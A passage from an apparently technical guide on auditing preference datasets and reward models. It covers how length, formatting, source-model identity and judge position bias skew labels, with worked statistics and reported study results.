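| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 23 | 1.13 |

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback is less skewed because its judge scored specific qualities before the label was derived. They also conclude that GPT-4's judgments favor length and formatting more than people's do. The table is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the people and GPT-4 judged different answers by different models.

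In LMSYS-Arena, chosen responses contained exclamation marks more often than rejected ones (18.5% versus 15.8%), but in UltraFeedback they contained them less often (22.5% versus 24.0%).

Some skews are smaller, and some run in the opposite direction. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to rank answers from five versions of a Llama model. Each ranking implies a winner for every pair of answers, and the longer answer won 53.7% of the 149,290 implied comparisons. The paper describes this as a mild preference that does not explain its ranking of the models, which is fair for an evaluation. The same skew would be more concerning in training data, since the skew that misled the WebGPT reward model was only two percentage points larger.

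*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) examined preference data built from weak models and found that the chosen responses were generally shorter than the rejected ones. The authors suspect that the small models that wrote the rejected responses sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. In Tülu 3, an established preference dataset used for comparison, chosen and rejected responses had largely similar statistics.

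Filtering can unintentionally reverse a length skew. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* tested three methods that estimate which examples matter most for training and keep only those. Before filtering, the shorter response was chosen in 40.3% of pairs. When each method kept a tenth of the data, that share rose to 80.6% with TracIn, 57.2% with influence functions and 45.3% with TRAK, compared with 39.9% for a random tenth. These figures come from a single random seed, and the paper does not claim that the shift harmed the trained models, but they are still a good reason to repeat the length check after every filtering step.

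### Small averages that hide strong skews

Chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF have almost the same average length, yet in the helpfulness part, length alone provided 0.037 bits of information about the label, as much as a predictor with about 61% accuracy would. The averages may be close because the full dataset also contains harmlessness comparisons, where a short refusal can beat a long, dangerous answer and so offset the preference for length elsewhere. Oprea and Bâra found that most pairs differ little in length but a few differ greatly, so the average also combines very different cases.

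These two problems call for two breakdowns, one by task type (such as coding, factual questions, creative writing and safety) and one by the size of the gap. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, the longer response won 62% of the time. The table shows, with invented figures, one way that overall rate could arise.

| Length gap within the pair | Pairs | Longer response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4,000 | 51% |
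| 10% to 50% | 4,000 | 63% |
| Over 50% | 2,000 | 82% |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 62% |

Among pairs with a large length gap, a model could get four labels in five right by picking the longer response, which the overall figure of 62% doesn't show. The longer response could also win at moderate gaps and lose at extreme ones, for example if the longest responses were full of repeated text. Absolute length also matters. *VaPR* (2025), a study of preference data for models that read images and text, reports results separately for responses above and below 100 tokens. In the competing datasets, the long responses showed larger differences in length and style between chosen and rejected.

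A yes-or-no feature, such as the presence of a list, can only be tested on pairs in which one response has it and the other doesn't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset, which was used to train several leading reward models. When only one response was formatted as a list, the judges chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used technical jargon.

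An average over all pairs would dilute such a preference. If a fraction d of pairs differ on the feature, and the response that has it wins a fraction w of those, then the feature is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones by

d · (2w − 1).

With w = 0.655 and d = 0.1, the gap is only 3.1 percentage points. Someone who sees lists in 31% of chosen responses and 28% of rejected ones could easily dismiss a strong preference for lists.

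The effects of length and formatting also need to be separated. A simple way to do this is to repeat the list comparison on pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If the preference for lists disappears, length probably caused it.

### Splitting pairs by which response the feature favours

Shinoda and colleagues test whether a reward model relies on a feature by splitting a test set in two. The chosen response has more of the feature than the rejected one in the favourable half, and less in the unfavourable half. When the feature is length, always picking the longer response scores 100% on the favourable half and 0% on the unfavourable half. A model that ignores length should score about the same on both, provided the halves are equally difficult.

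They applied this to three reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs where the better answer is known. FsfairX has about 7 billion parameters, GRM has 2 billion and INF has 70 billion. Each cell below gives accuracy on the favourable half, then the unfavourable half.

| Feature | FsfairX | GRM | INF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 95.1% / 77.9% | 89.9% / 89.3% | 96.7% / 95.7% |
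| Paragraph breaks | 93.2% / 75.6% | 92.8% / 90.7% | 97.8% / 93.9% |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8% / 71.1% | 94.3% / 85.6% | 97.9% / 90.7% |

FsfairX loses 17 points of accuracy when the better answer is the shorter one. These pairs are unlikely to be simply harder, because GRM and INF score almost equally on both halves of the data. Penalising length also narrowed FsfairX's gap, which further suggests that difficulty isn't the cause. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every character raised its accuracy to 85.1% where the better answer is shorter, and lowered it only to 93.5% on the other half.

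The halves can be very unequal. On pairs where the rejected response has more bold text, FsfairX and INF both scored 66.67% and GRM scored 100%. Those scores could come from a group of only three pairs, so we can learn almost nothing about bold text from them. Such a table should list the number of pairs beside each accuracy.

The split can also point to the wrong feature. For FsfairX, it shows a gap of almost 20 points in favor of exclamation marks. But when Zhang, Xiong and colleagues gave the same model 200 pairs that were identical except for exclamation marks, it scored the version with them higher only 28.5% of the time. The gap most likely appears because answers with exclamation marks also tend to have something else that the model scores highly, such as length or bold text. In the researchers' test of bold text, the model scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs.

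Developers can use the split before preference optimisation by training a small reward model on most of the new pairs and testing it on the rest. A large gap in accuracy between favourable and unfavourable pairs means a model trained on this data learns to rely on the feature. The test labels come from the same judges as the training labels, though, so some of the "errors" on unfavourable pairs may be cases where the judge was wrong.

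### How little biased data it takes

A skew that affects few pairs can still matter. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested this by adding a format preference to otherwise clean data. They took 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different quality scores and deleted every example containing the pattern under study, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the pattern and the rejected response was the same text without it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on each mixture.

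The test used another 200 pairs, each with two answers that differed only in the formatting pattern. An unbiased reward model should score the formatted answer higher about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

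With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points when the preference is near 50%, so any effect from the smallest number of bold-text pairs was too small to distinguish from noise. The smallest number of list pairs, at most about 100, raised the preference for lists by 20 points. At 0.7% of the training data, or at most about 500 pairs, both bold text and lists had large effects.

The experiment's design made the bias easy to learn. The planted pairs differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the label. The experiment also removed every other example with the pattern, so the reward model never trained on a pair in which the formatted answer lost. In ordinary data, lists appear in both winning and losing answers, alongside real differences in quality, so a dataset with 1% of skewed pairs won't necessarily produce a biased model. Still, the result shows that the overall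 share of affected pairs is a poor measure of risk, and that a consistent preference involving a rare feature deserves attention.

Even without any planted pairs, the reward model preferred bold text in 57.5% of cases, about two standard errors above half, so deleting the pattern did not make the model neutral either. Using this baseline reward model to label new data for DPO produced a language model that wrote even more bold text and lists than the one it started from.

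### What has changed in newer reward models

That experiment dates from 2024, and developers have since tried to remove these biases from their training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of the rankings. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. A model unaffected by padding should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or padded.

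All five models showed a statistically significant length bias on this test, but in different directions. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, favoured padded answers. It often picked the correct answer when that answer was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several of the newer models penalised length so strongly that they preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the bias towards long answers.

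An overall correlation can hide this reversal. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, gave higher rewards to longer responses across RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. But that correlation is calculated across answers to different prompts, and prompts that need long answers may also get good ones. Comparing answers to the same prompt, with correctness held fixed, removes this confound.

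Format preferences have also persisted. INF showed almost no length gap on RewardBench, but Shinoda and colleagues also ran it on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the correct and incorrect answers. INF was 92.8% accurate when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 52.4% accurate, close to guessing, when the incorrect one did. The favourable and unfavourable split had shown little of this difference, perhaps because RewardBench contains few pairs in which style and correctness conflict so sharply.

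*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to a few internal features of the reward models. The researchers had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove only the markup, and looked for features that responded to the difference. Switching off ten of these features improved accuracy on the RM-Bench pairs where the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. This suggests that formatting contributed to the models' mistakes.

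### Is a preference for length a fault?

For long-form writing, a skew towards length may be legitimate. Most answers in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) run to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and short answers are more common among the rejected ones. According to the paper, this need not indicate a bias towards length. Many of the chosen answers came from large commercial models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models, so the longer answers may have been better.

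In medicine, the evidence points the other way. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between answers to clinical cases with separate ratings of accuracy and harm. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical ratings. This held for both short and long case descriptions, so case complexity doesn't explain it.

Neither finding settles the matter for another dataset, because both come from answers that differ in many ways at once. Agreement between judges doesn't settle it either. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers assess legal work, points out that raters may agree because they all respond to the same surface cues.

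Comparing pairs matched on content can reveal length bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked a language model to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, then to shorten the result. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both carried any traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. They preferred the longer version in 33.7% of cases, while four reward models trained on Skywork data preferred it in 60.1%. Only 89 pairs remained after removing ties and split votes, so the human figure could be anywhere from about 24% to 44%, which is still below half.

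For lists, by contrast, the reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. By this test, the models' higher scores for lists were not a fault on these questions. However, the appendix prints the wrong instruction for one of the rewriting steps, so it is hard to verify exactly how the list pairs differed.

The same study suggests that checking the labels alone can miss a length bias. In the sample of Skywork training pairs, length correlated about as strongly with the labels as with people's choices between the rewritten answers. The labels thus didn't favor long answers, but the models trained on them did. This bias may have come from the underlying language models, or from features that often accompany length, such as lists.

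Matched pairs made by padding an answer can test whether judges prefer extra words, but not whether they prefer extra information. Testing that requires someone to add a useful step or example and confirm that it is correct. Fein and colleagues hold only correctness fixed. Under their standard, a reward model can take length into account as long as this doesn't lead it to rank a wrong answer above a right one. This standard is easy to defend in mathematics but much harder to apply to a request for travel advice.

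**Condition on what the prompt calls for.** The other approach needs no rewriting. A person or language model first reads each prompt, without seeing the answers, and marks whether it calls for detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar label for lists, asking whether the user had explicitly or implicitly requested one. The longer response's win rate, measured separately for each group, then shows which explanation fits better:

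- If longer answers win mainly where the prompt calls for detail, the preference looks like a response to what users asked for.
- If they win just as often on questions such as "What year did the war end?", where a few words are enough, length itself is the more likely cause.
- If they win everywhere but only when the gap is moderate, judges may want a complete answer and then lose patience.

The second pattern still doesn't prove a length bias, because on short factual questions the longer answer may come from a better model that is also right more often. Comparing only pairs in which both answers are correct removes most of this problem. This check is worth doing before balancing the data on length, because balancing also removes pairs in which the longer answer was preferred because it was better.

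## Testing whether the source model gives the label away

The name of the model that wrote each response can predict the label better than length or formatting does. The reward model never receives this name, which datasets usually store in a separate column, but the text often reveals it. One test measures how well the names alone predict the labels, and another measures how accurately a classifier can identify the source model from the text.

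### Predicting labels from names alone

For each matchup, such as model A against model B, the predicted winner is the model that wins more often in the training part of the data. The same prediction is used for every pair with that matchup in the test part. A test pair counts as half right if both responses come from the same model or if its matchup never occurs in the training part.

Let s be the share of pairs that belong to a matchup, and w the fraction of those pairs won by the usual winner. With enough data, the expected accuracy is

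accuracy = sum over matchups of s · w,

where w is 0.5 for same-model pairs.

Four generators give only six matchups, but 21 give 210, and many of those may have too few pairs to show which model usually wins. In that case, fitting the logistic regression described earlier with one column per generator works better, since it gives each model a single strength. The regression needs far less data than separate matchups, but it can't represent a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Both methods can also miss a model that wins on coding and loses on essays, so repeating the test for each type of task helps.

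In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran the matchup test on three benchmarks of human preferences between AI-generated videos. They split each benchmark into five parts and predicted the preferences in each part from the other four. The table compares the results with those of two reward models that, unlike the matchup test, processed the videos.

| Benchmark | Generators | Names only | VideoReward | UnifiedReward-2.0-8B |
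|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.5% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 63.3% |

VideoReward had the highest average of nine reward models on the new benchmark that Li and colleagues built. But on all three older benchmarks, the source models' names alone predicted human choices better than VideoReward did. UnifiedReward-2.0-8B predicted them as well as the names did on one benchmark and better on another. On VBench-2.0, the best of the nine reached only 66.2%.

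The comparison favours the name-based predictor, because it trained on most of each benchmark's own labels. The generators also differed widely in quality. On VideoGen-RewardBench, the weakest won 16.8% of its comparisons and the strongest won 80.9%. Names will predict labels much less accurately when the generators are closely matched. Still, the result shows how much accuracy a reward model could gain on pairs like these by recognising which generator made each video.

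### A worked example

Suppose 6,000 of a dataset's 10,000 pairs compare a strong model's response with a weak model's, and the judge picked the strong model's response in 90% of them. In the other 4,000 pairs, the same model wrote both responses, so the names don't help predict the label. The names-only predictor gets 5,400 of the mixed pairs right and, on average, 2,000 of the same-model pairs, for an accuracy of 74%.

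Each mixed pair supplies 0.53 bits of information about the label and each same-model pair supplies none, so the average is 0.32 bits per pair. That is almost twice the 0.17 bits per pair that a predictor with 74% accuracy and equal confidence on every pair would extract.

A reward model that judged content equally well on every kind of pair could reach the same 74%. The total doesn't distinguish the two, but a breakdown does:

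| Pairs | Number | Names only | Equal skill on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model won | 5,400 | 100% | 74% |
| Weak model won | 600 | 0% | 74% |
| Same model wrote both | 4,000 | 50% | 74% |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 74% | 74% |

Reinforcement learning compares answers from a single model, so the same-model row is the closest guide to how useful the reward model will be. In that row, the model names don't help predict the label, because both answers come from the same model.

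### Recovering the generator from the text

A reward model can use authorship only if the source can be identified from the text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how often it can. They collected responses to 799 open-ended prompts and trained logistic regressions to identify the source. No prompt had responses in both the training and test data. With one model from each of eight families, including Llama, Claude and Gemini, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

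| Features | Original text | Surface cues removed | Fully paraphrased, surface cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and formatting | 52.4% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7% | 49.6% | 41.8% |
| Words and character sequences | 80.1% | 67.8% | 53.9% |
| All features, with a text embedding | 81.4% | 67.0% | 55.9% |

To remove surface cues, Modarres and colleagues cut words from both ends of each response, stripped the formatting and punctuation, and lowercased the text. The classifier still identified the correct model two-thirds of the time, so removing Markdown from a preference dataset will not hide which model wrote each response.

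Related models are harder to tell apart, but they don't always write alike. For six pairs of Llama models, the classifier with all features was between 61% and 72% accurate, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was higher for three pairs in which the smaller model was trained by distillation, meaning that it learned from the larger model's outputs. It reached 75% for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair.

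Modarres and colleagues also tested light fine-tuning by adding a learned update to a model's weights at increasing strengths. The stronger the update, the easier it was to tell the fine-tuned model from the original, but accuracy at telling neighbouring strengths of the Llama version apart stayed close to chance. In datasets that mix successive checkpoints of one model, the checkpoints may be similarly hard to tell apart. The paper also cites earlier work that distinguished models differing only in training details such as initialisation or data order.

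The classifier's accuracy also depended on the type of task. When trained on other prompt collections, it identified the source model for 95% of argument and advice responses, but only 36% of rewrites and 39% of answers that combined given sources. Rewriting leaves a model less room for its own habits, so the source model may be harder to identify in a dataset made mostly of edits than in one made of open questions.

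These accuracies are for single responses. A preference pair makes the task easier because the classifier can compare the two responses and decide which model wrote each. If its scores for the two models vary independently and follow bell curves of equal width, 72% accuracy on single responses becomes about 80% on pairs, and 61% becomes about 66%.

The 80% figure shows how much of the names' predictive power could reach a reward model. In the worked example, a classifier that picks out the strong model's response in 80% of mixed pairs, with mistakes unrelated to who won, predicts the label in

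0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of those pairs. Across the whole dataset, including the same-model pairs, that makes 64%, compared with 74% from the stored names. The names-only score is a good estimate of the risk only when the text identifies the authors almost perfectly.

If the dataset doesn't name the source models, a developer can generate new responses to the same prompts with the models that probably wrote the originals, train the classifier on these new responses, and run the names-only test with the names it predicts. But the classifier can only choose from the models it was trained on, so it will assign a response from any other model to whichever one the response most resembles. Modarres and colleagues note that real attribution may involve models outside the list.

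### Labels assigned by construction

In three of the eight kinds of pair in IsoVRBench, the stronger model's video is always the preferred one. Each compares a video from Wan2.2-T2V-A14B with one that a smaller, weaker model generated from the same prompt.

Li and colleagues checked this rule by showing human raters 45 pairs of each kind, and the raters agreed with it on 98%, 98% and 100%. The rule seems safe for models this far apart, although even 45 pairs with no disagreements are compatible with an error rate of about 6%. It becomes less safe as the models get closer. The rule would reverse the judge's choice in 600 of the 6,000 mixed pairs in the worked example.

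In a constructed dataset, the stronger model wins every pair, so the labels also can't show how often the weaker model should have won. The only way to find out is to send a sample to a judge and count reversals and ties separately. With 300 pairs and a reversal rate near 10%, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a 3% rate from a 10% one.

### Better models or familiar authors?

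Stronger models write better answers on average, so the model names in the worked example could predict 74% of the labels even if every label were correct. The score alone can't show whether a reward model will learn to score answers by quality or by authorship. Also, if the judge always read the strong model's answer first, position bias would look like a preference for that model.

To separate the explanations, developers can train a small reward model on part of the data and test it in three situations where knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't reliably indicate its quality.

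When one model wrote both responses in a pair, the source model can't be used to predict the label. A reward model that does well on pairs from two different models but little better than chance on these has probably learned to judge responses by which model wrote them. Some drop is normal, though, because two answers from one model also tend to be closer in quality. Having a second judge label the same pairs shows how much agreement is possible. If the second judge agrees with the original labels 80% of the time and the reward model agrees with them 52% of the time, the difficulty of the pairs is not enough to explain the reward model's low score.

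IsoVRBench avoids this problem by building pairs from the same generator with a known answer. In one kind of pair, the worse video is the better one with six segments in the wrong order. Human raters identified the better video in all 45 pairs they judged. UnifiedReward-Flex-9B averaged 79.7% on comparisons between strong and weak generators but scored 47.7% on the reordered videos. It scored about 78% on two other kinds of same-generator pair, in which the worse video had either a mismatched detail or lower visual quality. The model was therefore not relying only on which generator made each video, but its accuracy on pairs from different generators hid its inability to judge the order of events.

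Text datasets can use the same design. In one part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the correct response follows an instruction such as avoiding a certain letter, and the incorrect ones don't. All the responses to each of these prompts come from a single model, so that a response that breaks the instruction isn't compared with one that follows it but comes from a model that writes less well.

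An **upset** is a pair in which the usually weaker model won. A reward model that follows authorship will get these wrong even when it does well overall. Labelling errors are also concentrated among upsets. Suppose the judge mislabels 5% of the 6,000 mixed pairs at random, and the strong model wins 90% of the labels. The strong model must then have written the better answer in about 5,667 pairs. The judge would mislabel 283 of those, and would correctly label 317 of the 333 pairs in which the weak model did better. Nearly half of the 600 recorded upsets would therefore be errors, and a perfect reward model would agree with only 53% of the upset labels. A developer should have the upsets judged again before drawing conclusions from them.

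The held-out generator test removes every pair that involves one generator, trains on the rest, and then measures how the reward model scores the missing generator's answers. The names-only predictor has no information about a generator absent from its training data, so any skill the reward model shows on these answers must come from their content or from the generator's resemblance to other models. The test should also leave out close relatives of the missing generator, because Modarres and colleagues found that related models can be hard to tell apart.

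Li and colleagues could make a similar comparison without retraining a model, because VideoReward had been trained on videos from only two of the four generators in VBench-2.0. The table shows each generator's win rate according to people and according to VideoReward's scores.

| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Wins according to people | Wins according to VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
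| Kling | Yes (other versions) | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1% | 40.9% |
| Sora | No | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6% | 41.1% |

VideoReward overrated both familiar generators and underrated both unfamiliar ones. CogVideo is the clearest case, because the 40.9% is close to the 44.8% of comparisons it won in the training data. With only four generators, this is suggestive at best, and Li and colleagues estimate the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at one in eight.

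Win rates alone can also be misleading. After further training on the kinds of pair in IsoVRBench, VideoReward became more accurate on VBench-2.0, but its win rates for Kling and CogVideo moved further from the human win rates, to 81.2% and 9.7%. A reward model that always favours the better generator exaggerates that generator's lead but still gets most pairs right. The held-out test should therefore report both accuracy on individual pairs and win rates.

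### What reward models memorised from 21 generators

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied the effect of source models in PRISM, a dataset of real conversations with 57,900 preference pairs from about 1,400 people. In the first turn of each conversation, the user scores up to four responses from a pool of 21 models. The winning model then writes both responses in every later turn. As a result, roughly a third of the pairs contain two responses from the same model, and the rest contain responses from different models.

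They trained 25 reward models, all based on Llama-3.2-1B, each on a different subset of the data. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets. For every pair, they averaged the probability that the models gave to the recorded choice, first over the 20 models trained on that pair and then over the other five. The difference between the two averages measures how much the models memorised the pair. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.60, for example, the memorisation score is 0.35.

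Next, they trained a small network to predict these three numbers from features of each pair, such as the source models, the difference in length and the gap between the user's two scores. The table shows how much each of the three most influential groups of features changed the network's predictions on average.

| Feature group | Pairs included in training | Pairs held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
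| Source models | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gap between the user's scores | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The source models had the most influence on all three. The reward models had learned a clear ranking of the 21 source models, close to the users' own. When a highly ranked source model's response lost, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they had not. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associate certain source models' habits with user preference and memorise the exceptions.

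That conclusion is plausible, but the upset calculation above suggests that labelling errors also contribute. Upsets contain more than their share of these errors, and a model can fit a wrong label only by memorising it. The reward models also did worse on same-model pairs, but in PRISM those pairs come only from later turns and involve answers of similar quality, so authorship may not fully explain the difference.

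The ranking of feature groups also depends on the measure. When each group predicted the memorisation score alone, the source models explained just 2% of the variation and the gap between the user's scores explained 21%. The source models' influence on memorisation appears mainly in combination with other features.

The design has limits, most of which the authors acknowledge. Five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates, and the results show associations rather than causes. Training lasted three passes over the data because the aim was to study memorisation, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer runs gave results that correlated strongly with the original ones, but the authors draw no firm conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

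A single Llama model wrote every response in the paper's second dataset. Reward models reached 69% accuracy on it, compared with 63% on PRISM, so a dataset can be learnable without differences between generators. Using one generator removes the shortcut of recognising the source model, but not every trace of how the data were collected. In this dataset, the reward models had to memorise the choices of less educated users in particular, and nearly all of those users had joined in a second round of recruitment.

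### Reward models lean towards familiar styles

Some of a reward model's preference for particular source models comes from the language model it was built on, and no check of the preference data will find that part. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, then compared the rankings. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than those built on Qwen or Tulu did, and reward models built on Qwen and Tulu likewise favored responses from their own base models. Since every reward model scored the same responses, differences in quality can't explain the gap.

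The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the reward models were separated by training data. The training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference set, which includes responses from a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's responses more than models trained on the Skywork set did.

Fein and colleagues measured familiarity without using generator names. They computed each response's probability per byte under one language model and subtracted the median for a panel of other models. A high value means the response is unusually typical of that model. Across 4,800 responses and ten language models, the absolute correlation between this value and the reward averaged about 0.1 for each of five reward models. It reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, and its sign varied with the style. These correlations pool different prompts and don't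 control for quality, so they may partly reflect differences in answer quality.

The same measurement can be a feature in a surface-only predictor, even when the dataset doesn't store model names. However, it requires the probabilities that a language model assigns to a given text, which many commercial models don't provide.

A reward model's preference for a familiar style may even appear to help training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a Tulu model that started with an average score of 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Nine reward models built on Tulu and trained on matching prompts raised that score to about 60. Three built on Llama scored higher on RewardBench 2 than any of those nine, but raised the Tulu model's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style may partly explain the difference. If so, switching to a different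 base model changes whose answers the reward model favours, even if the preference pairs stay the same.

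## Measuring whether labels survive an order swap

A developer can use the stored data alone to test whether length, formatting or source model predicts the labels. Position bias usually doesn't show up in that data, especially if the responses appeared in random order, so detecting it requires labeling the pairs again with the answers swapped.

### Running the swap

The judge compares the same two responses, A and B, in two runs, reading A first in one and B first in the other. Everything else stays fixed, including the instructions, the model version, the limit on output length and the temperature (which controls how random the output is). Each run is a new conversation, so the first verdict can't influence the second.

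Most prompts name the responses by position, for example "Response 1" and "Response 2". These names stay in place when the responses swap, so the test measures bias toward a name and bias toward a position together. Both distort the preference labels in the same way, so there is usually no need to separate them.

The next step is to translate each verdict back to the response it refers to. A judge that answers "Response 1" both times has picked A in one run and B in the other, although the raw answers are identical. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a statistical model of conflicting judgments, makes this conversion before any other calculation.

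Judges sometimes give no usable verdict. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B as judges. Llama gave a valid answer in both orders on only 1,831 of 2,400 pairs from MT-Bench, a dialogue benchmark, while each Qwen3 model did so on at least 2,380. The missing pairs may differ from the rest, so the results should include how many there are.

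Labelling every pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments. A random sample of 1,000 pairs estimates the flip rate to within about three percentage points, but it doesn't show which labels outside the sample are unstable. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict which labels would flip from the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given a random pair that flipped and a random pair that didn't, their predictor gave the flipped pair the higher risk 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. The method needs access to the judge's activations, and they haven't tested how many second judgments it would save.

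### Four outcomes, and ties

If the judge has to choose a response each time, every pair has one of four outcomes.

| Choice when A is first | Choice when B is first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A twice |
| B | B | B twice |
| A | B | First position twice |
| B | A | Second position twice |

Let N be the number of pairs with a choice in both orders, F the number in which the first position won twice, and S the number in which the second position won twice. Then

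flip rate = (F + S) / N,

position bias = (F − S) / N.

The position bias is how much a response's chance of winning rises, on average, when it moves from the second position to the first. It is negative if the judge favours the second position. If the judge favours neither position overall, F and S should be about equal, and a difference of more than about 2√(F + S) is unlikely to be due to chance.

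Many judges can also declare a tie. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pairs:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A twice | 330 |
| B twice | 270 |
| First position twice | 180 |
| Second position twice | 60 |
| Tie in one order only | 120 |
| Tie in both orders | 40 |

The judge made a choice in both orders on 840 pairs. Its flip rate on these is 240/840 (29%), and its position bias is 120/840 (14 percentage points). With all 1,000 pairs in the denominator, the flip rate falls to 24%. If a tie in only one order also counts as a failure, the rate rises to 36%.

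Published figures differ in how they treat ties. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts a pair as inconsistent only if the same position wins in both orders. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, also counts a pair as inconsistent if it is a tie in one order but not the other. By that stricter standard, its eight judges had an average error of 31.4%, and the best had 24.4%.

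Forbidding ties makes the table simpler, but Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that you can't tell from forced choices how often a judge would have called the responses equal.

### Why the flip rate alone misleads

A judge can change its verdict when the answers swap places because it responds to position, or because the answers are so close that its verdict varies from one reading to the next. The formulas below separate these two causes. They are derived rather than measured, and they assume that the judge's verdicts on a pair are independent.

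For one pair, let p be the probability that the judge picks A when A is first, and q the probability that it picks A when A is second. The first position wins twice with probability p(1 − q), and the second position wins twice with probability q(1 − p). Adding these gives

flip rate = p + q − 2pq.

Now suppose that the judge reads the pair twice in the same order. The two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) if A is first both times, and 2q(1 − q) if A is second both times. The average is

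same-order disagreement = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves

excess = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)².

The excess is zero only if position makes no difference. The table compares two judges on a pair like this.

| | p = 0.82, q = 0.38 | p = q = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| A twice | 31.2% | 38.4% |
| B twice | 11.2% | 14.4% |
| First position twice | 50.8% | 23.6% |
| Second position twice | 6.8% | 23.6% |
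| Flip rate | 57.7% | 47.1% |
| Same-order disagreement | 38.3% | 47.1% |
| Excess | 19.4 points | 0 |
| Position bias | 44 points | 0 |

The second judge has no position bias, but it flips on 47% of readings because the answers are close. The two judges' flip rates differ by only 11 points, so a rule that rejects any judge that flips on more than 40% of readings would reject both.

Across a whole dataset, the excess is the average of (p − q)², and the position bias is the average of p − q. A judge might favour the first position by 40 points on coding questions and the second by 40 points on essays. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, the position bias is zero but the excess is 16 points. Both are therefore worth reporting, broken down by task.

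Three readings per pair are enough to estimate these quantities. The judge reads the pair twice in the same randomly chosen order, then once with the responses swapped. Comparing the first two verdicts gives the same-order disagreement, and comparing the first and third gives the flip rate.

The two judges in the table have almost the same underlying preference for A. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method for combining judgments from people and language models, extend the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number for each judge:

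log-odds of p = d + b,

log-odds of q = d − b.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Let d be the difference between the judge's scores for A and B, and let b be the judge's bias towards the first position. For both judges in the table, d is about 0.5, but b is about 1 for the first judge and about 0 for the second.

Averaging p and q doesn't fully remove the bias. For the first judge the average is 0.60, slightly below the 0.62 it would be without position bias. With b = 3 the average would drop to 0.52, and a real preference for A would almost disappear. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate d directly.

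### What repeating the same order can show

Shaik and colleagues ran the same-order control on 100 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark for language-model judges in which each pair has a reference answer. The judges always produced their most probable next token. Repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping the responses changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

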